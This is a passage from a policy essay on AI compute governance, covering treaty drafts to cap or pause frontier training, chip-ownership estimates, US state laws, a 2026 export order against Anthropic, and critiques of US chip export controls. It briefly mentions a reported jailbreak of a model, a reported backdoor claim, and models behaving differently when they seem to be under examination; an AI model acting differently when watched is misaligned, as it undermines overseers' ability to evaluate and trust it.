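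A pause is harder to enforce. Suppose states agree to stop all frontier development and, to make sure of it, set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does. Ten thousand hidden chips would exceed that limit in three days, and 1,000 chips would exceed it in a month. Inspectors would have to find the sites, which would look like supermarkets, before the run began, because a model can be copied as soon as it exists.

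Known data centres also become more dangerous under a pause, because most would still be running existing models for customers and could be switched to training. If the owner of 100,000 chips switched them all, it would take 29 days to pass 10²⁶ FLOP but only seven hours to pass 10²⁴. Monthly inspections might be frequent enough to enforce the cap, but enforcing the pause requires detecting the switch within hours, which is why the MIRI draft calls for continuous on-site checks. A secure on-chip mechanism would also help most here, because it could stop the training immediately.

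The lower limit also requires more accurate accounting. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 96% of them, and inspectors should be able to detect that with even a crude power meter and a quick check of the declared jobs. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use slightly under 1%. If inspectors could account for only 99% of the chips' use that month, the unexplained 1% would be enough for a violation.

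Better algorithms would gradually make a cap harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and ten thousand hidden chips could train it in 32 days instead of 290. After a little over four years, it would need only 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep preventing the same model, states would have to keep lowering the cap, until they were looking for very small sites. The MIRI draft restricts research largely to slow such algorithmic progress.

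Limiting the speed of computing as well as the total would also gain time. *A Narrow Path* would forbid anyone to exceed 10¹⁹ operations a second, according to thresholds collected by Koopmanschap and Barten. That is roughly the rated speed of 10,000 H100s. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take over three years even if no chip sat idle, so inspectors at declared sites would have plenty of warning. Limiting networking, either in the cables or in the chip, could enforce a similar cap on speed.

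### Breaches and countries outside the agreement

Under the MIRI draft, a state suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition's executive council could then order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, a low limit if suspects could be hiding containers of 100 chips.

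The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look bad, and Baker and colleagues point out that states could treat a failure to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Under the draft, the two governments would also run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to whatever the coalition's technical staff learn. The system would still work better for catching violations by third countries than for settling a dispute between the United States and China.

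If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. A state would need credible evidence and would have to publicly state its target and when it would stop. It would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that stating these terms openly makes deterrence clearer and abuse less likely. But a promise not to retaliate is easy to doubt when the target is a nuclear power's data centre. If the United States or China breached the treaty, the more likely penalty is that the other would resume training too.

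An off-switch in the chips would offer a less violent response. The drafters mention mutual kill switches and jointly controlled licences, similar to those proposed for FlexHEG, as ways to make withdrawal harder, but left both out of the main text in favour of what they call minimal deterrence. A state that withdrew would instead have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A major power would be unlikely to comply, since it would be withdrawing because it no longer accepted the agreement's terms.

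Treaty members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that never joined. They would also need authorisation to sell those states other fairly advanced chips, including phone processors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and the earlier MIRI catalogue also include export controls on AI chips. A treaty meant to protect everyone would therefore deny hardware to some countries, much as American policy does now.

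The exclusion has a good safety reason, because unmonitored chips in any country could defeat the limit. It also differs from the American controls in that a country could end it by joining, and could still rent computing power at monitored sites in the meantime. But the council could amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, so India or Brazil would be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing could change. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need the approval of both governments, which would tend to preserve the advantage of countries that already had the factories.

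Export controls can also make an agreement easier to reach, since fewer governments have to take part. Scher and Thiergart add that the United States might not need a treaty if export controls and strong security preserved its lead, because it could then regulate frontier AI at home without fear of foreign competition. The 2025 draft, however, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before others caught up.

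### Political demand

Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their agreement. But late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and strong public support for going ahead. Neither condition for lifting the ban mentions chips or any other way to check that countries are obeying it.

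The dispute over access to chips threatened to affect the first Chinese–American dialogue on AI safety in late 2026. It is a poor start for talks about inspecting chips, but it gives each side something to offer. The United States could relax some controls in return for verification, as Shavit suggested, although China would probably want access to American data centres too.

The MIRI draft includes a slower path that would suit talks at this stage. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and some tracking of their own hardware. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including the location and size of the data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. Verified limits would come only after that. None of the early steps needs a new chip, and each would let a country check the other's declarations against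 what its intelligence agencies already knew.

The same authors make recommendations for the United States that overlap with the aims of the Chip Security Act. They want the government to start tracking AI chips, study smuggling routes, develop location verification and keep the supply chain within a small group of countries. They also want it to work with other large AI powers on sharing the locations of big data centres, which the bill does not cover.

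Demand could grow quickly. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI-assisted terrorist attack, and compare it with the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons sooner than anyone might have expected. If such an attack happened in the next year or two, whistleblower programmes, interviews and inspectors would be available almost at once, but secure chips would be available only if somebody had already spent several years developing them.

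## Whether chip rules would bind American frontier developers

The treaty drafts would limit training in the United States as well as in China. American chip policy restricts domestic training much less, since the Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips. This gap matters for safety because most frontier training seems to happen in the United States, on chips that American companies own.

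### Where the computing is

No public register records both the owner and the location of AI chips, so an estimate has to combine separate data on each. The research group Epoch AI publishes both. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. To work out where the computing went, Epoch AI used customs records and figures for China's own production.

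Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to break down chip ownership at the end of 2025. Of a world total of 20.2 million, 15.7 million belonged to companies that Epoch AI could name, 1.12 million to Chinese customers, and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

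The named American companies therefore owned about 78% of the world's computing, but only 72% was in the United States, so some of their chips must be abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track location, though it notes that American hyperscalers often build data centres in other countries. The companies can own at most 72% of the world's computing at home, because that is the country's total. If they keep practically none in China, they own at most 18% abroad, so at least 60% must be at home.

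| Part of the world's AI computing | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | Customs estimate | 72% |
| Outside the United States and China | 100 − 72 − 10 | 18% |
| Owned by named American companies | 15.7 / 20.2 | 78% |
| Owned by those companies at home | From 78 − 18 up to 72 | 60–72% |
| Owned by those companies abroad | From 78 − 72 up to 18 | 6–18% |
| Owned by others outside the United States and China | From 18 − 18 up to 18 − 6 | 0–12% |

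If an export rule had been in force since 2022, it would have covered at most 28% of this computing power. The true figure is lower because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Some of the rest belongs to American companies, which could vouch for their own chips under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act. The bill would most affect foreign owners outside China, who hold at most 12% of the total.

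### How much of it frontier developers use

Most of the world's AI chips do something other than frontier work, such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the largest frontier developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
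| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
| Total | 6,127,000 |

All five are American companies or belong to one. Together they used about 30% of the computing power sold by then. Newly sold chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the amount running at around 16 million, which would raise their share to 38%.

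Nobody has published how much of the five developers' computing was abroad. If it was distributed like that of the named American companies in general, 8% to 23% was abroad, leaving 4.7 to 5.7 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Two sites held over a million of these at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about 500,000 at an Amazon campus in Indiana, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 in Memphis, Tennessee.

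Suppose, in the export rule's favor, that every Chinese-held chip was also doing frontier work. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Adding these to the 1.12 million that Chinese customers bought openly brings the Chinese total to 1.78 million and the frontier total to 7.9 million. The American developers' domestic computing would still be 60–72% of the frontier total, so a rule on exported chips would not cover at least three-fifths of frontier computing. It would also not cover some of the remainder, which includes Huawei's chips and smuggled ones.

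The underlying figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's sales come largely from analysts' estimates, checked against the companies' spending. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Chinese figures exclude computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the customs estimate covers a slightly different period. The proportions may also have changed, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months.

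These gaps are unlikely to reverse the result. The five developers would have to keep more than a third of their computing abroad for the domestic share to fall below half. In an older Epoch AI dataset of individual chip clusters, the United States also had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025. Better evidence on location is coming, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing.

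A small share abroad could still matter for safety. Six per cent of the world total is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. An American developer could do its most dangerous training on exported chips, but it could just as easily do it at home, where the export rule would not apply.

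### Proposals that would cover domestic chips

Few proposals outside the treaty drafts would put a chip mechanism on these domestic machines. The clearest comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), written in response to a White House request for ideas, proposes "continuous affirmative licensing", a form of offline licensing for chips that power the riskiest models.

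BIS would run the scheme for clusters above a set amount of computing power. Authorised servers would regularly send each chip a signal to renew its licence. A chip would shut down if the signal failed or if it detected that it was outside an approved area. Van Beek compares this to a dead-man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go. The licence requirement depends on the model and the size of the cluster, so as written it would apply in Texas as well as in Malaysia.

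The justification is mostly geopolitical. Van Beek puts the licence in a chapter on ending the "free giveaway" of American technology to adversaries, and the name for the covered models, RESTRICT, begins with "Regulated Export Systems". The same document recommends a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control, but does not link it to the chips. Van Beek had worked for Senator John Thune, now the Republican majority leader, for twenty years, and may have thought a Republican White House would be more receptive to an argument about adversaries.

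The licence would be awkward to use as a limit on training. Van Beek wants an expert body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to decide which models it covers, based on intelligence assessments and the models' potential for use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. But officials can judge that potential much better once a model exists. The cluster-size threshold could apply before then, but Van Beek gives no number for it.

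The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had made a similar request in 2024. Its response to a Senate plan for AI called for developers to train advanced systems on chips with secure hardware, alongside licences for exports to restricted countries. Other safety groups have limited their proposals to exports. In the 2025 consultation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommended location verification, along with licensing and notification for export-controlled chips. The White House's final plan included location verification but not FLI's domestic licence.

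O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, describing offline licensing as something governments might adopt if the risks warranted it and national regulation authorised it. They want engineers to build tools that governments can "choose to use (or not use)". Their first example concerns chips at risk of theft or diversion abroad. But they also argue that commercial pressure may lead companies to release models without enough testing, and that government bodies are better placed to insist on safety. Both points apply to American developers at least as much as to foreign ones.

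Each licence would name a single chip and carry a higher number than the previous licence, so the owner could not use it twice or copy it to another machine.

How tightly licences would bind a developer depends heavily on how much computation each one allows. At the speed used in the earlier treaty calculation, 100,000 H100s do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. If the authority issued a month's allowance at a time, a developer could finish a run of that size before the first renewal. A weekly allowance would limit the computation between renewals to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but would require four times as many renewals.

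A licence also counts all the work a chip does, regardless of purpose. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users. A regulator who refused to renew the licences because of a training run might cut off those users too, unless the chips could distinguish between the two kinds of work. The developer would know that officials would hesitate to use such a severe penalty.

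### What binds or guides American developers now

State laws are the main binding rules specific to frontier developers in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires most reports within 72 hours. Illinois also has a law for frontier developers.

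California's and New York's laws apply to developers based on how much computation they use, but neither requires chips to measure it. Officials rely on developers' own figures, which Ansari identified as a weakness. Neither law limits the size of a training run.

The White House accord covers the whole country but has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nvidia could put a hardware governance mechanism in most of the chips the other five companies buy, but the reported terms don't mention one.

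Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested another way to check developers. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Those two companies used 48% of the five developers' computing at the end of 2025.

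| Rule or promise | Legal force | Who does the checking | Chip feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Binding | State officials, mostly from developers' reports | None |
| New York's law | Binding from January 2027 | State officials, mostly from developers' reports | None |
| White House accord | None | Auditors from outside the company | None reported |
| Amodei's proposal | None so far | Evaluators working inside the company | None |

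Embedded evaluators have some advantages over hardware. A person inside the company can ask why a team skipped a test, or notice that a model behaves differently when it seems to be under examination. A chip can count the FLOP in a training run, but that count doesn't show whether the plan for the run is reckless. Evaluators could also start work on existing hardware, while on-chip metering is still in development.

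Evaluators have less to offer a foreign government, because a Chinese official has no particular reason to trust people whom an American company has let in. Joint American and Chinese inspectors, as in the MIRI treaty draft, would help, but admitting them is a much bigger concession than Anthropic and OpenAI have made. Evaluators also cannot stop a training run unless someone gives them that power, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave.

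### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The strongest recent action against an American frontier model relied on export law. On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

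American export law covers software and technical data, and has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s established that governments can control code. A company that emails model weights to Beijing has plainly exported them, but Hoefer points out that the rules fit poorly when the weights stay in an American data centre and a foreign user receives only a chatbot's answers.

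The government's reasons are disputed. Officials were alarmed when another company reported a "jailbreak" of Mythos, a way round its safeguards. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models behaved the same way. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. According to a later single-source report, officials were also worried that a group linked to China had used Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. BIS had not published its letter, so outsiders could not settle the dispute.

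Hoefer distinguishes two possible grounds for such an order. Officials might restrict a model only if it gave an adversary abilities that no other available model did, or they might restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only against an order based on the first ground. The second could cover nearly every frontier model and would be easier to apply, because officials wouldn't have to compare each model with all its competitors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already tests frontier models before release, but no published standard specifies which results should lead to restrictions.

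The order shows that Washington can act against a domestic developer quickly and without any mechanism in its chips. Anthropic has offices, staff and assets in the United States, so an official letter was enough. A location check would have been useless because the government was concerned about the users' nationality, not the chips.

The order was oddly targeted for a safety measure, though, because BIS asked Anthropic to keep the models only from foreigners. Americans lost access because the company could not separate the two groups, and a company with better identity checks could have kept serving them. The order, as reported, also did not stop Anthropic from training a more powerful model. The company released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac.

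### The case for treating domestic developers differently

O'Gara and colleagues observe that hardware mechanisms may be most valuable where "legal remedies or other existing approaches cannot be trusted". This gives policymakers a good reason to put them on exported chips first. A regulator in Washington can send investigators to a data centre in Indiana, demand documents and take a company to court, but it cannot easily inspect a data centre in a country that refuses to help, or fine a shell company that has disappeared.

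The ownership figures strengthen this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, mostly from a few large cloud companies. If Congress required those companies to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule would cover much of frontier training through a handful of businesses that already measure their customers' usage. Adding a tamper-resistant meter to millions of chips would cost far more and take years. Heim made a similar point about duties on cloud companies, which is even more persuasive when the companies are all in one country.

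American regulators have weak legal powers over frontier developers. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York allows $3 million for repeat offences. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Bad publicity may worry these companies more than the fine. Neither state's law gives inspectors a routine right to enter a data centre and measure its computation.

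More fundamentally, a court can punish a developer only for breaking a rule, and none of the American measures described here forbids a training run above a given size. An investigator in Indiana would have nothing to enforce, even with better hardware. The asymmetry argument is a fair answer to people who want licensing chips in American data centres today, but its supporters should then back a domestic limit that ordinary law can enforce, because without one they are just excusing the developers with the most computing.

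Even a strong American law would not reassure China. Chinese officials cannot subpoena Google, and would be unwise to rely on an American court to protect them from a secret American training run. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement between governments would need verification that neither side can evade. They would put mechanisms on foreign chips because legal remedies can't be trusted abroad, and China has the same reason to distrust legal remedies for a data centre in Indiana. Their reasoning therefore also supports putting mechanisms on American chips when another country's consent matters.

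China would also be hard to persuade if it had to give up more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has about 10%. If American developers could still train models of any size, accepting checks on its own chips would help preserve a lead that China wants to close. China might still want a limit if it feared losing control of its own AI, but it could impose one without an agreement with Washington.

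Binding American developers would not be enough to bring China into an agreement, for the reasons its reaction to the H20 suggests, but it would give American negotiators something to offer. They could rely on inspectors instead of chip features, as the treaty drafts mostly do at first, provided the inspectors included people China trusted.

### Legal limits on monitoring at home

A chip that reports to the government from an American data centre would raise constitutional questions that an exported chip mostly avoids. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because the hotels could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Court noted that it had recognised only four industries as so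 closely regulated that looser standards apply: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards.

Congress could try to add frontier AI to that list, or could design the monitoring so that companies can challenge a demand before complying. A chip that signs one statement that a run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP would be easier to defend than one that sends the government a continuous record of its work. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends collecting only a few critical facts, such as whether a run exceeds a threshold, and leaving out the training data. It would also allow snapshots of model weights, which is harder to reconcile with companies' interest in secrecy because the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets. Shavit's fingerprints would disclose much less than these snapshots.

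Bernabei and colleagues compare the problem to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. The FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone that a suspected terrorist had used in San Bernardino, and Apple argued that the government had no right to force it. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could decide, so the courts left open how far the government can go in making a company help bypass the security of the company's own product. A chipmaker ordered to add a reporting feature might raise similar objections, though an order based on a new statute would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI's did.

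The companies may resist less than this history suggests. Bernabei and colleagues note that Altman had asked the Senate for an American-led international agency to verify computing, and leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. They conclude that the main obstacle is political rather than technological. This was too optimistic about the technology, since two years later Ansari still rated secure on-chip metering as needing research. Their evidence also shows little about how a company would respond to a requirement it could not drop.

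The government would need new authority as well. BIS can license exports, transfers abroad and the release of technology to foreigners, but export law gives it no general power to license how an American company uses its own chips inside the United States. Van Beek wanted the president to order BIS to set up the FLI scheme, but a court might well find that such an order exceeded the president's authority. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a wider system, licensing frontier hardware and the creation and release of frontier models, would need substantial new legislation. Until Congress passes it, officials would have to work with existing powers, as BIS did in June.

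### Dormant features in domestic chips

Domestic chips may have some of the necessary features anyway if chipmakers keep one design for all markets. Nvidia's recent products already work somewhat like this. An American cloud company that declines Fleet Intelligence still has Blackwell chips that can sign a statement about their firmware.

Developers' own security needs may also lead them to adopt chips that a regulator could use to restrict them. The H100 has circuits that encrypt traffic between the chip and its server, and O'Gara and colleagues think later chips may also encrypt the links between processors, because developers want to protect their model weights from theft. Whoever issued the encryption keys could then limit how many chips work together. A developer might buy this feature to keep spies out and later find that a regulator could use it to cap the size of a cluster.

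However, features that spread through Nvidia's exports would not reach many of the chips that frontier developers use. Google trains on its own TPU chips, which at the end of 2025 provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the world total. Anthropic's site in Indiana uses Amazon's Trainium2. Google and Amazon have mostly kept these chips for their own data centres, including those that rent to others, so they have little need to meet conditions for exporting them. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Congress would probably have to name such chips in a domestic law to cover Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

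A dormant feature in Nvidia's chips could save years if Congress later decided to limit training. It would save the least time on counting FLOP accurately, because that would need better circuits.

American companies have reason to be wary of this convenience. A future administration could try to activate the feature for purposes other than safety, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much central control over chips could lead to surveillance and suppress legitimate work. BIS issued the June order by unpublished letter on disputed facts, so a developer would understandably not want the same office to hold the keys to its data centre. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring, before the chips ship, a published compute threshold and a court's approval for any activation, and by giving one of the signing keys to a body outside the executive branch.

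## The critique that safety arguments legitimise American technological dominance

The United States restricts foreign buyers of AI chips far more than it restricts its own developers, and some critics think the language of AI safety makes this easier to defend. A government that only wanted to stay ahead would have to justify putting its lead above other countries' wish to catch up. If it says powerful AI is too dangerous to spread, the same restriction seems to benefit everyone, and countries that object seem reckless. The researchers who first made the safety argument may be sincere, but the critics object that the US government applies it abroad and exempts the companies most likely to build the dangerous systems.

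Xiao, of Tsinghua University, warns in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy* goes further, describing national security itself as mainly a means of maintaining and expanding state power, often making people less safe.

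The critique usually combines three claims, any one of which could be true without the others: that compute governance began as a way to prevent misuse by anyone and then narrowed to China, that the resulting controls block the cooperation needed for safety, and that countries without chips have to live under rules they did not write.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework is a good test of the critique because it covered the whole world. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It sorted countries into three tiers:

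| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

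Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards a Tier 2 country's cap. A government could double the cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.

Companies could also get more chips by applying to BIS for approval, which required meeting American standards for cybersecurity, physical protection and staff vetting. An approved company from Tier 1 could build data centres in most of the world, as long as it kept at least 75% of its AI computing in Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An approved company from a Tier 2 country could buy about 320,000 H100s over two years. As Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes, the framework would also have extended export controls to model weights. These controls covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

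In justifying the framework, the White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It also said it wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". Shortly before the framework came out, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had described the administration as willing to share more computing power on strict conditions that would promote American ideas of good AI practice, keep chips from reaching rivals and reduce Chinese technological influence.

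The caps made little sense as a limit on dangerous training. At the speed used in the treaty calculations, a Tier 2 country using its basic allowance of 50,000 H100s for one run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. An approved local company with 320,000 H100s would need about nine days. The caps were better suited to keeping the largest clusters in the United States and its partner countries. By December 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 35 times the basic national cap.

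The security conditions have a better safety case. Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, so it matters how well a foreign data centre guards them. But security matters just as much at a data centre in Texas, and a developer that trained only in the United States did not need the approval.

The framework also treated chips in the same country differently depending on who owned them. An approved American company with two million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in one Tier 2 country, nearly three times the basic cap for all the unapproved buyers there. A local company would have needed approval from American officials to match that. The US government would therefore have decided who could use chips on a large scale in a country that supplied the land and electricity for them.

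Location verification built into chips would make such a system easier to run. Per-country caps are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, and the same feature used to confirm that a chip is outside China can show that it is in Brazil.

According to the R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, the framework caused a significant diplomatic backlash by putting many allies in Tier 2. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

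Washington dropped the framework partly because foreign governments were angry, which is hard to reconcile with critics' view that it proves a settled plan for dominance. The withdrawal is also awkward for supporters who defended the framework as a safety measure, because BIS did not discuss what would happen to the risk without it.

### Whether compute governance narrowed to China

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the American chip controls to two ideas. One is compute governance, which he says first became popular among people working on AI alignment. The other is the belief in Washington that the United States should exploit "choke point" technologies. In his account, researchers in 2021 and 2022 worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and this worry "morphed" into a focus on China.

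Some early work fits Triolo's account. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report he cites, dealt with criminals and terrorists as well as states. Sastry and colleagues point to a 2020 proposal by Miles Brundage and others for a pilot project in measuring compute, meant to make AI developers in general more accountable. Triolo also notes that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, supported CSET, and that former CSET staff helped shape the Biden administration's controls.

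But the dates do not support a simple change from one aim to the other. In December 2019, CSET's Saif Khan was already recommending export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve the advantage of the United States and its allies over China. Triolo presents the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an indirect source of the choke-point idea, but Bostrom doubted it. Triolo quotes him in a footnote as thinking that a small group was more likely to get far ahead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

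American export policy also aimed to keep a technological lead long before the AI safety debate, so officials did not need safety arguments to adopt that goal. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* discusses a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, who found that Cold War controls on scientific and technical knowledge were meant to secure "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union.

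In September 2022, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced chip export controls that October, it cited Chinese weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses as reasons. It did not mention the danger of anyone losing control of an AI system.

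Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, later explained the reasoning behind the chip controls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, citing national security uses, the economic benefits of a lead and the value of being ahead during a difficult economic transition. The controls came out before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies took scaling very seriously. Compute governance may have had its greatest influence here, by giving officials a reason to think that chips would matter so much.

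People worried about catastrophic risk had not agreed on the policy in advance. A post from that month, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, noted that the administration seemed to share its readers' belief in transformative AI, but still asked them how the controls would affect existential risk.

The evidence suggests that two lines of thought met in 2022, rather than one turning into the other. Triolo is right that American policy turned mainly against China, but some of the safety literature continued to favour cooperation. In 2024, for example, Sastry and colleagues proposed testing compute monitoring in pilot projects modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.

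### Whether the controls block cooperation

More importantly, Triolo claims that American policy has "blocked" progress towards an international safety regime. He argues that no guardrails can work worldwide without China, and that China is unlikely to help design them with a government that is trying to hold back China's AI industry. Several Chinese AI organisations were on US blacklists, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. No leading Chinese AI company came to a 2025 safety meeting in Singapore, although Chinese researchers did. Triolo also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips.

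The record since 2022 suggests that "blocked" is too strong a word for what export controls have done to cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. In February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the association's experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risk and might be influencing China's leaders. It listed several obstacles to their working with the United States: the uncertain future of the US government's AI testing centre, the Trump administration's preference for talking about opportunity, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Export controls contribute to the hawkish attitudes, but they can't explain the other two obstacles.

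Unofficial talks have also continued. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes several recent dialogues between Chinese and American experts on AI and international security. In 2026 the two governments agreed to restart official talks on AI even as Washington was expanding its restrictions. In another article, Tsinghua CISS warns that reciprocal measures could still undermine these talks. Its example, which reverses the H20 dispute, is that a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally.

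Chinese readers also retain some interest in what American advocates of chip controls write about safety. Amodei supports strict controls and has described the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential WeChat account nevertheless faithfully summarised his January 2026 essay on AI risk and called him "gentle and elegant". This suggests that supporting export controls does not discredit everything else a person says, though it does not show that China would agree to inspections.

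Loosening the controls has not obviously helped either, since no safety agreement followed the Trump administration's approval of H20 and H200 sales. This is only weak evidence, because the administration did not ask for one. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Jensen Huang persuaded the president to drop the H20 ban by arguing that America gains if China depends on its chips. The decision was commercial, so China had no reason to offer a concession on safety in return.

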